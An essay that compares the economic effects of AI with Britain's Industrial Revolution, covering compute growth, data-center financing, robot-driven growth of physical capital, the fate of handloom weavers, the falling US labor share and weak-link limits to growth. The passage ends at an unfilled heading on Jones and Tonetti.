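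The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. These construction times are approximate because Epoch AI dates the start of work from satellite images and permits, and usually assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Two years is still a long time compared with the hours it takes to copy a model. Each site needs land, permits, a large grid connection and cooling equipment.

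Chips lose value much faster than steam engines did. Boulton and Watt's Smethwick Engine pumped water for a canal near Birmingham from 1779 to 1891, though few engines lasted that long. Growiec and colleagues use a depreciation rate of 31.5 percent a year for computers and 2.6 percent for buildings. At those rates, a computer keeps 15 percent of its value after five years and a building keeps 88 percent.

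This rapid depreciation matters little while the total is growing fast. If we treat the 31.5 percent as lost capacity, chip owners who start the year with 100 units and want to finish it with 260 have to buy 191.5 units. Only 31.5 of those, about a sixth, are replacements. If they wanted to stay at 100 units instead, they would still have to buy 31.5 a year, whereas a mill owner who stopped buying steam engines could run the old ones for decades.

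### Who pays for the chips

The investment is already large by historical standards. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of American output in early 2026, twice its earlier share and slightly above the average share of output that Britain spent on railways between 1830 and 1855. In June 2026 it projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations later that year, which would make them more dependent on borrowing.

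Observers disagree about whether money is the main limit. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck and cites an estimate by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its main evidence is that investors committed nearly $50 billion of debt to Anthropic's expansion, although the company had annualized revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced the plan.

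About $35 billion of that debt pays for chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and $15 billion pays for data centers. Most of the debt is safer for investors than a plain loan to Anthropic, because Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. The chip investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and asked for 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it does not back. The case shows that a fast-growing laboratory can borrow on this scale with strong backers, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if those backers became cautious.

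That could happen in a downturn. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of some 200 technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust. It estimates that AI infrastructure currently earns 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers in service, a higher share than in earlier busts, but that revenue must grow 64 percent a year to cover the sites that companies have committed to for the next two years. A bust would probably do more lasting damage to AI capacity than a railway bust did to transport, because track stayed useful for decades, while today's chips will lose most of their value in five years.

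Even without a bust, computing power cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for long unless economic growth speeds up too. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. If computing power per dollar improved 40 percent a year, a rate chosen for illustration, spending would have to rise 79 percent a year to sustain that growth. After five years it would reach $18 trillion, about 15 percent of today's world output. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu similarly estimated that the compute used for the largest models could grow another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before the buildout took a sizable share of world output.

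### Growiec's division into hardware and software

Economists usually divide production into capital and labor. Growiec and colleagues divide it into physical action, which they call hardware, and the instructions that direct it, which they call software:

output = F(hardware, software)

hardware = human muscle + machines

software = human thinking + computer programs

Machines can replace muscle as hardware, and programs can replace thinking as software. But hardware and software are complements, since useful work needs both physical action and instructions.

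In these terms, the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle with machines while people still did all the thinking. The number of machines grew faster than the number of skilled workers, so thinking became scarce and better paid. AI replaces the thinking, and because programs cost almost nothing to copy, Growiec and colleagues assume that they will be copied until they use all the available compute. Once AI can do all the cognitive work in the economy, hardware becomes the scarce input, and compute in particular becomes the bottleneck.

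Suppose an economy has 100 units of hardware and 100 of software, with people supplying 90 of the software units and programs supplying 10. The elasticity of substitution between hardware and software is 0.5, and output is 100. Ten times as many programs would raise software to 190 units and output to 131. A hundred times as many would raise software to 1,090 units and output to 183. Without more hardware, output can never reach 200. If hardware doubles along with the hundredfold increase in programs, output rises to 338. Copying programs can therefore bring a large gain early on, but growth then depends on how fast people or robots can build hardware.

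Growiec (2025), in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, expects AI that can do all essential cognitive work to raise the economic growth rate about tenfold, and eventually to the growth rate of compute. The longer paper suggests that output could double every two to three years, or grow 26 to 41 percent a year. These forecasts are weaker than the framework itself. Compute can grow many times faster than the economy today because it is a small part of all capital and the rest of the economy pays for it. It could not keep doing so if it made up half of all capital. In the model's long run, output grows only as fast as hardware in general, including power stations and buildings, and the current growth of chip sales is weak evidence of how fast that will be. The model also treats energy and raw materials as free and unlimited.

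American data from 1968 to 2019 fit the idea that human thinking still limited growth. Growiec and colleagues estimate that the stock of digital software grew 4.8 percent a year and physical capital 2.8 percent, while total output grew only 2.7 percent. These estimates are rough because no statistics separate machines from their software. The researchers inferred the split partly from how much manual work people do in the jobs that use each kind of equipment.

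### A "horsepower explosion"

Some AI researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that AI soon far exceeds human intelligence. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu objected that this was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Britain gained a great deal of mechanical power, but he pointed out that farming, transport, law and finance also changed and people moved to cities. He expects AI to speed up growth dramatically, but thinks many other things have to change along with it.

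Crafts's figures support the steam side of this comparison. Steam horsepower increased 32-fold between 1760 and 1830 but added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Steam also did not prompt the inventions that transformed cotton production. According to von Tunzelmann, whom Crafts cites, all the major advances in textile machinery were first developed for other kinds of power.

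The best reply is that horsepower could not supply any of the other changes on Besiroglu's list. A steam engine could pull a train, but people had to survey the route, draft the act of Parliament, design the bridges and keep the company's accounts. Capable AI could do much of that work for thousands of projects at once. Growiec and colleagues make a related point about jobs. During the Industrial Revolution, employers needed more people for mental work as machines took over physical labor, so the period offers no example of machines replacing mental work.

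The reply shows that abundant intelligence is more useful than abundant horsepower was, but not that it is enough. Britain had about 7,000 miles of railway by the early 1850s, and once the surveys and drafting were done, someone still had to buy the land and lay the track. Kishtainy draws on work by the economist William Nordhaus to argue that much of the economy is physical and likely to remain so, citing cutting hair and comforting toddlers as examples. Besiroglu is probably right that many things must change together, but with AI, those that consist mostly of paperwork, design and calculation could change much sooner than they did in Britain.

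### What copying speeds up

Copying removes the delay between learning how to do a job and having a large workforce that can do it. Suppose AI models did the work of a million people today. After four years, they would do the work of about 450 million people if the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold a year, or 39 million if it grew 2.5-fold. Nobody would have to train the additional copies, so the gap between the two totals comes entirely from how much chips improve and how many of them factories can produce.

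The gain is greatest for work that people already do on computers, such as programming, bookkeeping and legal drafting. A firm that wants more of this work done can rent more AI the same day, provided a supplier has spare chips. For physical work, the firm would also have to buy a robot, which someone would have to build. Even for office work, a shortage of chips would hold back every user at once, as Anthropic's customers found in April.

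This difference is fairly strong evidence that the transition would be faster and more abrupt than Britain's, because computing power is already growing far faster than steam power ever did. It is much weaker evidence that growth would reach 30 percent a year, because that would require people to build chips, power stations and most other equipment far faster than they do now.

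## Robots and factories: how fast physical capital could double

Some researchers expect AI to speed up physical production too. Davidson, who wrote the 2021 growth forecast for Open Philanthropy, published *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) with Rose Hadshar at the research organization Forethought. The paper, which they present as a rough research note, describes robots and factories that make more robots and factories, until the amount of physical work they can do doubles in days or weeks. They expect this growth to begin after AI has taken over most thinking work, and to be slower at first.

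### Why British machines could not multiply on their own

Nineteenth-century workshops used machines to make machines, but every machine needed people. Suppose a workshop has ten lathes and ten workers to run them. Ten more lathes would add little to its output until the owner found ten more workers, and other people would have to dig the extra coal and smelt the extra iron. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a shortage of workers has limited the gains from adding machines ever since, and note that capital has grown only about as fast as output since the Industrial Revolution.

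If AI-run robots could mine, machine, assemble and repair, the workshop's owner could order ten robot workers along with the ten lathes. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole can produce everything it consists of without any single robot having to copy itself.

### AI directing human workers

The first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages needs no new robots. Manual workers wear cameras and microphones, or carry phones, so that AI can watch the work and advise each person as they do it. AI also redesigns production and coordinates large projects. The two estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. They get that figure by multiplying a factor of two for better individual work, three for better-run firms, and two for office workers who move to manual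 jobs after AI takes over their old ones.

The first two factors come from differences that already exist. American laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms suggest that the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. The most productive firms produce about three times the average.

Tenfold is probably too high. Some firms are productive because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the two factors counts part of that advantage twice. In the earlier illustrative formula, doubling the workforce without adding tools raises output by only 41 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so it is doubtful that the workforce would even double. Another reader thought the estimate too low for poor countries, where workers have more room to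 improve, and Davidson and Hadshar agreed that it might be.

Even a threefold gain, if spread over ten years, would make physical output grow about 12 percent a year, five times Britain's peak rate for its whole economy. That growth would then stop, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

### Factories that run without people

In the second stage, robots replace manual workers, and the relevant measure becomes how long the stock of robots and other equipment takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

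The first estimate is based on American manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. This calculation leaves out human labor, which is roughly half the cost of making equipment, but Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also expect better management by AI to cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

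The second way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at the pace of a very good worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories in weeks, and factories currently take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would do the design and office work. MacAskill and Moorhouse also get a payback time of under six months, after allowing $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and upkeep.

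The payback calculation is the weaker of the two because it values a robot's work at today's wages. Once there were as many robots as manual workers, that work would be much cheaper, so each new robot would take longer to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar also put less weight on this calculation. Their note is inconsistent about the result, giving a doubling time of about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix.

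Davidson and Hadshar expect doublings to get faster with practice. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Suppose the speed doubles after every three doublings. If the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the three after that take nine months, and the total never reaches six years. Nothing can double endlessly within six years, so the assumption must fail at some point. They note that it could fail if, for example, some kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than robots do and so slows the growth of the rest.

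### From one year to five

Suppose a factory's robots and machines weigh 100 tonnes and make another 100 tonnes of the same equipment in a year. The factory doubles in one year if none of the new equipment is needed elsewhere, such as in mines or on building sites.

Equipment wears out. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes by default that capital loses 6.5 percent of its value a year. At that rate the factory ends the year with 193.5 tonnes.

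The factory also needs metal and electricity. Suppose, for illustration, that the mines, refineries and power stations that supply it weigh another 100 tonnes. The factory has to make equipment for those too, so its 100 tonnes of output must now enlarge a system of 200 tonnes, and growth falls by more than half.

Someone has to prepare the sites and connect new equipment before it can start work. *GATE* assumes that investment takes about a year to become working capital. With a delay that long, each year's additions come from the previous year's output, which is smaller.

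Finally, people will want some of the output for themselves. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that the last row raises the share of output people keep from half to four fifths.

| Added assumption | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 year |
| 6.5 percent of equipment wears out each year | 93.5% | 1.05 years |
| Half of output goes to mines and power | 43.5% | 1.9 years |
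| New equipment waits a year | 31.5% | 2.5 years |
| People keep half of output for other uses | 15.2% | 4.9 years |
| People keep four fifths | 3.2% | 22 years |

Supplying the factory and building the sites slow growth more than wear does, but with both included the system still grows more than 30 percent a year. The share of output that people reinvest matters most. According to the reply to a reader's comment on *The industrial explosion*, the estimates assume people reinvest everything, and doublings would take five times as long at today's rate of about 20 percent. In the example, they take almost nine times as long at that rate, because replacing worn-out equipment uses up most of the investment.

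Investors would probably invest more than 20 percent if robots paid for themselves within a year or two. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect heavy outside investment until the market is saturated. In their example, automated factories could double in two years but use a quarter of their capacity to make other goods, so they double in about two and a half years.

### Machines that build with atoms

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines small enough to assemble things molecule by molecule. Davidson and Hadshar base their case for it on the fact that small things reproduce faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Fruit flies have brains and can move things, which shows that fairly complex machinery can copy itself within days. The note therefore gives days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of doubling. After a reader objected that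 engineers might do better than evolution, the reply withdrew the term "upper bound" and added that the limit might also be slower, because fruit flies can't rebuild an economy.

Another commenter argued that the comparison with biology makes fast doubling look too easy for machines. Animals eat material that other organisms have already prepared, at an energy cost of perhaps 1 megajoule per kilogram, whereas making industrial equipment from rock takes around 100. The reply was that duckweed, a floating plant, doubles in a few days using sunlight. But duckweed takes its carbon from the air and its minerals from water, and doesn't have to smelt anything. Organisms can copy themselves quickly with the right ingredients, but nobody has built a machine that can do the same with steel or copper, so this stage deserves little weight in a forecast.

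### The fastest build-outs so far

Britain's capital grew very slowly by comparison. Crafts's figure of about 1.5 percent a year between 1780 and 1831 implies that the whole capital stock would take 47 years to double. Even steam power took 14 years to double.

Later build-outs were much faster. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, four doublings in four years. China had about 940,000 industrial robots in 2020 and, according to Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025), just over two million in 2024. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the world's solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, or about one doubling every three years. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months.

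| Episode | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1831 | All capital | 47 years |
| Britain, 1800–1830 | Steam horsepower | 14 years |
| China, 2020–2024 | Industrial robots in use | 3.6 years |
| World, since 1976 | Solar capacity | 3 years |
| United States, 1940–1944 | Military aircraft made per year | 1 year |

These cases show that a one-year doubling is possible for a single product, at least for a while. But each of the fast-growing industries drew on a much larger economy. Aircraft makers took over car plants and hired people from other jobs, and solar firms bought glass and metal from industries that were hardly growing. If everything had to double at once, there would be no larger economy to draw on.

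Davidson and Hadshar expect a period when owners convert existing factories to making robots. This period could last some time. If robot production began with 0.1 percent of the world's industrial capital and its share doubled every year, it would take about nine years to reach half. For most of those years, it would be too small to raise world growth much.

### Robots in late 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry. At that pace the number doubles in eight years. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 percent of all new installations, but the federation expects the Chinese market to grow only 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial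 robot market* (2026).

The number of humanoid robots, which could use tools and workplaces designed for people, is growing much faster, from a small base. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (reported in Gasgoo, *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026). Other counts for the same months range from 19,100 worldwide (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) to more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

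Few of these robots do factory work. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 22,000 in six months and found that over 60 percent went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, as Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews. About 4,000 therefore went to factories and warehouses, while factories install some 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months.

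The best humanoids now match or beat people in narrow jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that cut threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. The sewing-technology company Aitu says its robot separates pieces of one fabric type correctly 97 percent of the time and could pay for itself in about 18 months. But its general manager says humanoids cannot yet run a whole production flow without people. A month earlier, Aitu's chief executive had put the robot's efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a person's, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Tide News (2026) on humanoids entering factories.

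A robot that rarely fails at a single step can still fail often at a whole job. If a job has twenty steps and a robot gets each right 97 percent of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. In September the robot maker Figure reported a similar rate for whole household tasks, such as making a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's data on human behavior completed 9 percent.

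### Skill, permits, ores and energy

Skilled fitting is still hard for robots. In the Tide News report, the engineer Tan Dapeng says that even tightening a screw requires lining up the threads and adjusting by hand when a nut is slightly off size. Experienced workers can also hear from a machine's vibration that something is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robot control mainly requires better algorithms and more computing power, which rapid AI progress would supply. Figure's jump from 9 to 56 percent partly supports this, since it came from training data, not new hardware. But collecting such data requires recording physical work, which is slower than copying text.

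Robots also have to get cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if robot prices fell as solar panel prices did, by about 20 percent with each doubling of production, a $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500 by the time factories made a billion robots a year. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, this price drop would cut the saving rate needed for 30 percent growth from 83 percent to 22 percent. Solar panels are an optimistic comparison, though, and if the price halved only once every five doublings, the robot would still cost about $10,000.

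Permits could delay all of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that delay would be very expensive, and that a single country willing to waive permits would soon have most of the world's industry. This is arithmetically plausible, since a country with 5 percent of world output, growing 30 percent a year while the rest grew 3 percent, would produce half the total in about 13 years. But it would have to buy ores and machines from countries that might refuse to sell.

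Mines take longer to develop than factories. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* cited averages of more than a decade to find and assess a deposit, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. The reply was that a three-year wait need not limit growth to one doubling every three years, because robots could build eight times as many mines at once. That is correct, but people would have to plan far ahead. If demand for metal doubled every year, mines that take 4.4 years to plan and build would have to be sized for 21 times today's demand.

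For copper, quantity is a problem as well as time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that using solar power to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated resources. They point out that ordinary rock contains far more, but at a concentration of only about 0.006 percent, so miners would have to process almost 17,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper unless engineers found a substitute. The known and estimated resources would allow about a thirtyfold increase in energy use, so copper need not prevent the first five doublings.

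Energy could limit how fast physical capital doubles. Another commenter noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy that went into making it, so a factory powered only by its own panels could not copy itself faster than that. Other readers replied that no physical law fixes that period and that better technology could shorten it. Early on, factories could also draw on existing power stations.

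Davidson and Hadshar argue generally that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. A reader pointed out that this overlooks the Malthusian economies of most of history. The reply narrowed the claim to the past few hundred years, when raw materials have taken only a small part of spending. England's switch from wood to coal removed a shortage, but it took generations.

People might also choose to stop this growth. Davidson and Hadshar say none of the stages is inevitable, and according to the replies to readers, the argument is about what is feasible, not what would be good. One reader doubted that any rainforest would survive such growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect economic and military rivalry to push countries to continue anyway, so restraint would probably depend on agreements between countries.

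The comparison with Britain holds best for physical capital, because people still build and run the mines, power stations and factories. There is strong evidence that this reliance on human labor favors a slower transition, for now, than progress in software alone would suggest. If robots replace human workers, capital could double in years instead of decades, which favors a much faster transition than Britain's. There is still little evidence that robots will do so soon.

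## Cotton mills that needed workers and AI that may not

In the British cotton trade, industrial machines complemented some workers and later replaced them. Spinning machines made handloom weavers scarce and well paid, but a generation later weaving machines were driving them into poverty. People who expect AI to differ from earlier technologies often say that industrial machines complemented workers, whereas AI will replace them. The cotton trade is a good test of the first half of that claim because it mechanized early and left records of employment and pay.

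### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Spinners make cotton into yarn, and weavers make the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work. The spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 power-assisted mules needed only 300. Weavers still worked at home on hand-powered looms. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how cheap yarn set off a boom in weaving. Weaving was easy to learn and the equipment cost little, so thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. The table gives the paper's figures, with pay in old pence, 240 to the pound.

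| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Cotton factory workers | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | | 60,000 | |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | 90,000 | 121 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 126,000 | 124 |

In 1806 a handloom weaver earned twice as much as a factory worker, but by 1820 he earned a fifth less than one. Average pay across the industry fell from 200 pence to 108 while the industry was booming. These figures are rough, because merchants paid weavers by the piece and some weavers produced much more than others. Some of the evidence of hardship also comes from weavers petitioning Parliament for help. But a week's pay also bought less food, falling from an average of 281 pounds of provisions in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

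Acemoglu and Johnson blame the water- or steam-driven power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but the timing only partly fits. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Even if each did the work of two handlooms, the looms of 1820 replaced only about 28,000 weavers, while 240,000 were still at work. Most of the fall in pay had already happened by then. Easy entry into the trade probably contributed, since the number of handloom weavers grew 30 percent between 1806 and 1820. Power looms did more of the damage later, when they were faster and there were far more of them, at least 100,000 by 1833.

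The weavers' high pay had helped bring the power loom into use. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2016) studied the first commercially successful design, which William Horrocks patented in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, the loom passed the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. Mill owners could still profit from it because they ran it for longer hours and hired women at lower pay. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one weaver and an assistant run two looms.

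Allen calculated the return on a mill with 100 such looms. At the prices of 1800–1814, a loom had to make 38 passes a minute to earn 15 percent a year. If handloom weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper, and a loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute to pay. Builders did not reach that speed until 1822. Linen makers in Ulster could have used almost the same looms, but wages there were so low that they still wove by hand in the 1840s. They switched after the Famine, when wages rose. In both places, inventors and mill owners turned to weaving machines when weavers became expensive.

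### Why factory weaving jobs grew

Factory weavers fared much better. The economist James Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that power looms eliminated 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Mill owners competed on price, so most of the saving went to customers, who bought far more cloth. Bessen's *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* finds that in the United States, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. If we ignore foreign trade, these figures imply that total hours of work more than tripled.

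The general rule follows from a simple equation:

employment = quantity sold ÷ output per worker

Suppose output per worker doubles and the price halves. If customers buy 2.8 times as much, employment rises by 40 percent. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, it falls by 30 percent. Employment grows whenever the quantity sold rises by a larger factor than the price falls.

Bessen argues that customers respond strongly to price cuts at first and weakly later. When cloth is expensive, people buy a few essential clothes. As the price falls, they buy spare clothes and then curtains. Eventually they have most of the cloth they want, and further price cuts add few sales. American mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

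Factory weavers also became more skilled. Once machines did most of the weaving, an employer gained more from a worker who could keep several looms running at once. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, finds that much of the labor saving came from what weavers learned on the job, not from new inventions. Weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' in the late nineteenth century. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *Mechanization Takes Command*, describe a similar pattern across American manufacturing, where machines copied some human movements and created demand for people to operate them.

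Bessen's account and the history of the handloom weavers are compatible because they concern different people. There were almost no factory weaving jobs at first, so their number could grow for decades while the much larger handloom trade collapsed. British cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and they relied heavily on women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily than experienced men.

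The growth in jobs also depended on the 2 percent of the work that people still did. Because 98 percent was automated, sales had to rise fiftyfold to keep employment constant. If 99.9 percent had been automated, sales would have had to rise a thousandfold, and if all of it had been, no increase in sales could have preserved any jobs.

### Wages before and after 1840

Wages across the economy rose slowly for decades, then quickly. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent. The labor share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the mid-nineteenth, then returned to its old level by about 1900.

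Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital. New techniques made factories and machines more profitable, but Britain had too few, so their owners received most of the gains. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year to over 20 percent. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and by the middle of the century Britain had enough capital to match the new technology. From then on, wages kept up with output because the additional machines needed people to run them.

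Historians disagree about how badly workers did before 1840. Clark estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen does, which implies that workers gained more than owners. Acemoglu and Johnson compare four estimates of the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833, which range from 8 to 40 percent, or at most about 0.5 percent a year. They attribute low pay partly to politics, since fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain together. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, wages recovered partly because the law changed, and investment alone might not have been enough.

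### What machines left for people to do

Industrial machines both complemented and replaced workers, and their effect on a given skill could change within a lifetime. Spinning machines replaced spinners but raised the value of hand weaving. Power looms then destroyed that value and later raised factory weavers' pay. By the mid-nineteenth century, a building laborer in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver.

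The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery while this was happening. In 1817 he denied that any new machine could entirely replace human labor. In 1821, probably influenced by the weavers' distress, he added to his main book a chapter about how machinery could hurt workers. He wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor."

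Nothing close to that happened in Britain, because each machine did only a few things. Many displaced spinners could take up weaving. Weavers had fewer choices, since most lived in Lancashire, where no other trade was booming and the factories were not yet hiring enough people. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, railways and heavy industry created many new jobs in design, repair, maintenance and office work from about 1850. No loom or steam engine could do these jobs. The same thing happened with the car, which Knowable Magazine gives as an example of optimism about technology. Carriage makers and stable hands lost work, while the oil industry and later motels hired.

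The difference between industrial machines and AI is narrower than people often claim. British workers displaced by machines could eventually move to tasks that no machine could do, although some waited most of their working lives. AI may not leave such tasks. A model that takes over bookkeeping might also be able to do the job the bookkeeper would retrain for, and its owner could deploy a copy in that job before the bookkeeper finished retraining. If AI could do both new and old tasks, growth would no longer depend on the size of the workforce.

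### The American labor market in late 2026

If AI is making workers less necessary, the American labor share should fall. It reached a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Commerce Department measures labor's share of income differently, and its figure fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income on that measure.

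Most of the decline in US workers' share of income happened too early for AI to have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives the Bureau's figure as 66.2 percent in late 1960 and mostly 54 to 57 percent since 2010. At least nine of the thirteen points lost since 1960 were gone by the 2010s. In a November speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), thinks that recent productivity gains also predate AI. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists the causes that economists dispute, including weaker bargaining power, automation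 of all kinds and changes in how businesses record income.

Allen's history gives another reason not to treat a falling labor share as proof that AI replaces people. Britain's labor share fell by about ten percentage points during industrialization, even though the new machines needed workers, and it recovered once investment caught up. A falling share today could likewise mean that capital is scarce and its owners are doing well for a time. Better evidence would be a share that kept falling as companies built more data centers, together with displaced office workers who could not find other work at similar pay.

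People still do much of the work that AI cannot, including most building, nursing and repair. Even in frontier laboratories, where AI writes most of the code, engineers direct the AI and check its code, much as factory weavers watched over several looms. It is unclear how long engineers will be needed for this, because a better AI model might learn to check code, whereas a power loom could not learn to supervise other looms.

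### How remaining human tasks limit growth

Tasks that AI cannot do provide work for people, but they can also hold back growth. Economists who expect AI to speed up growth only gradually often rely on this weak-links argument. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Nobody has become 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate.

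A formula shows how much unlimited automation of some tasks would add if nothing else changed. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half,

1 ÷ output = s ÷ (amount of the automated tasks) + (1 − s) ÷ (amount of the other tasks)

Here s is the share of income that the automated tasks earned before automation, and output and both amounts start at 1. If AI makes the supply of the automated tasks unlimited, the term with s shrinks to zero and output equals 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited software would multiply output by only 1/0.98, or 1.02. If tasks earning 40 percent of income became unlimited, output would be multiplied by 1.67.

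The result is very sensitive to the elasticity, σ, because the general formula raises 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Tasks in unlimited supply | Share of income | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Work done on computers, roughly | 33% | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| A larger group of tasks | 40% | 1.24 | 1.67 | 4.63 |
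| Almost everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The formula assumes that displaced workers add nothing elsewhere, but the spinners who became weavers did. Suppose AI took over the tasks that earn a third of income, and the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and raised the amount done there by half. With an elasticity of one half, output would reach 2.25 times its old level instead of 1.5 times. Over ten years, that would be growth of 8.4 percent a year instead of 4.1 percent. Both rates are far above today's and well below 30 percent.

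The historical record partly supports an elasticity below one. Computers accounted for about 4.3 percent of American business income at the end of the 1990s and about 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously in between. If businesses could easily have replaced other inputs with computing, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

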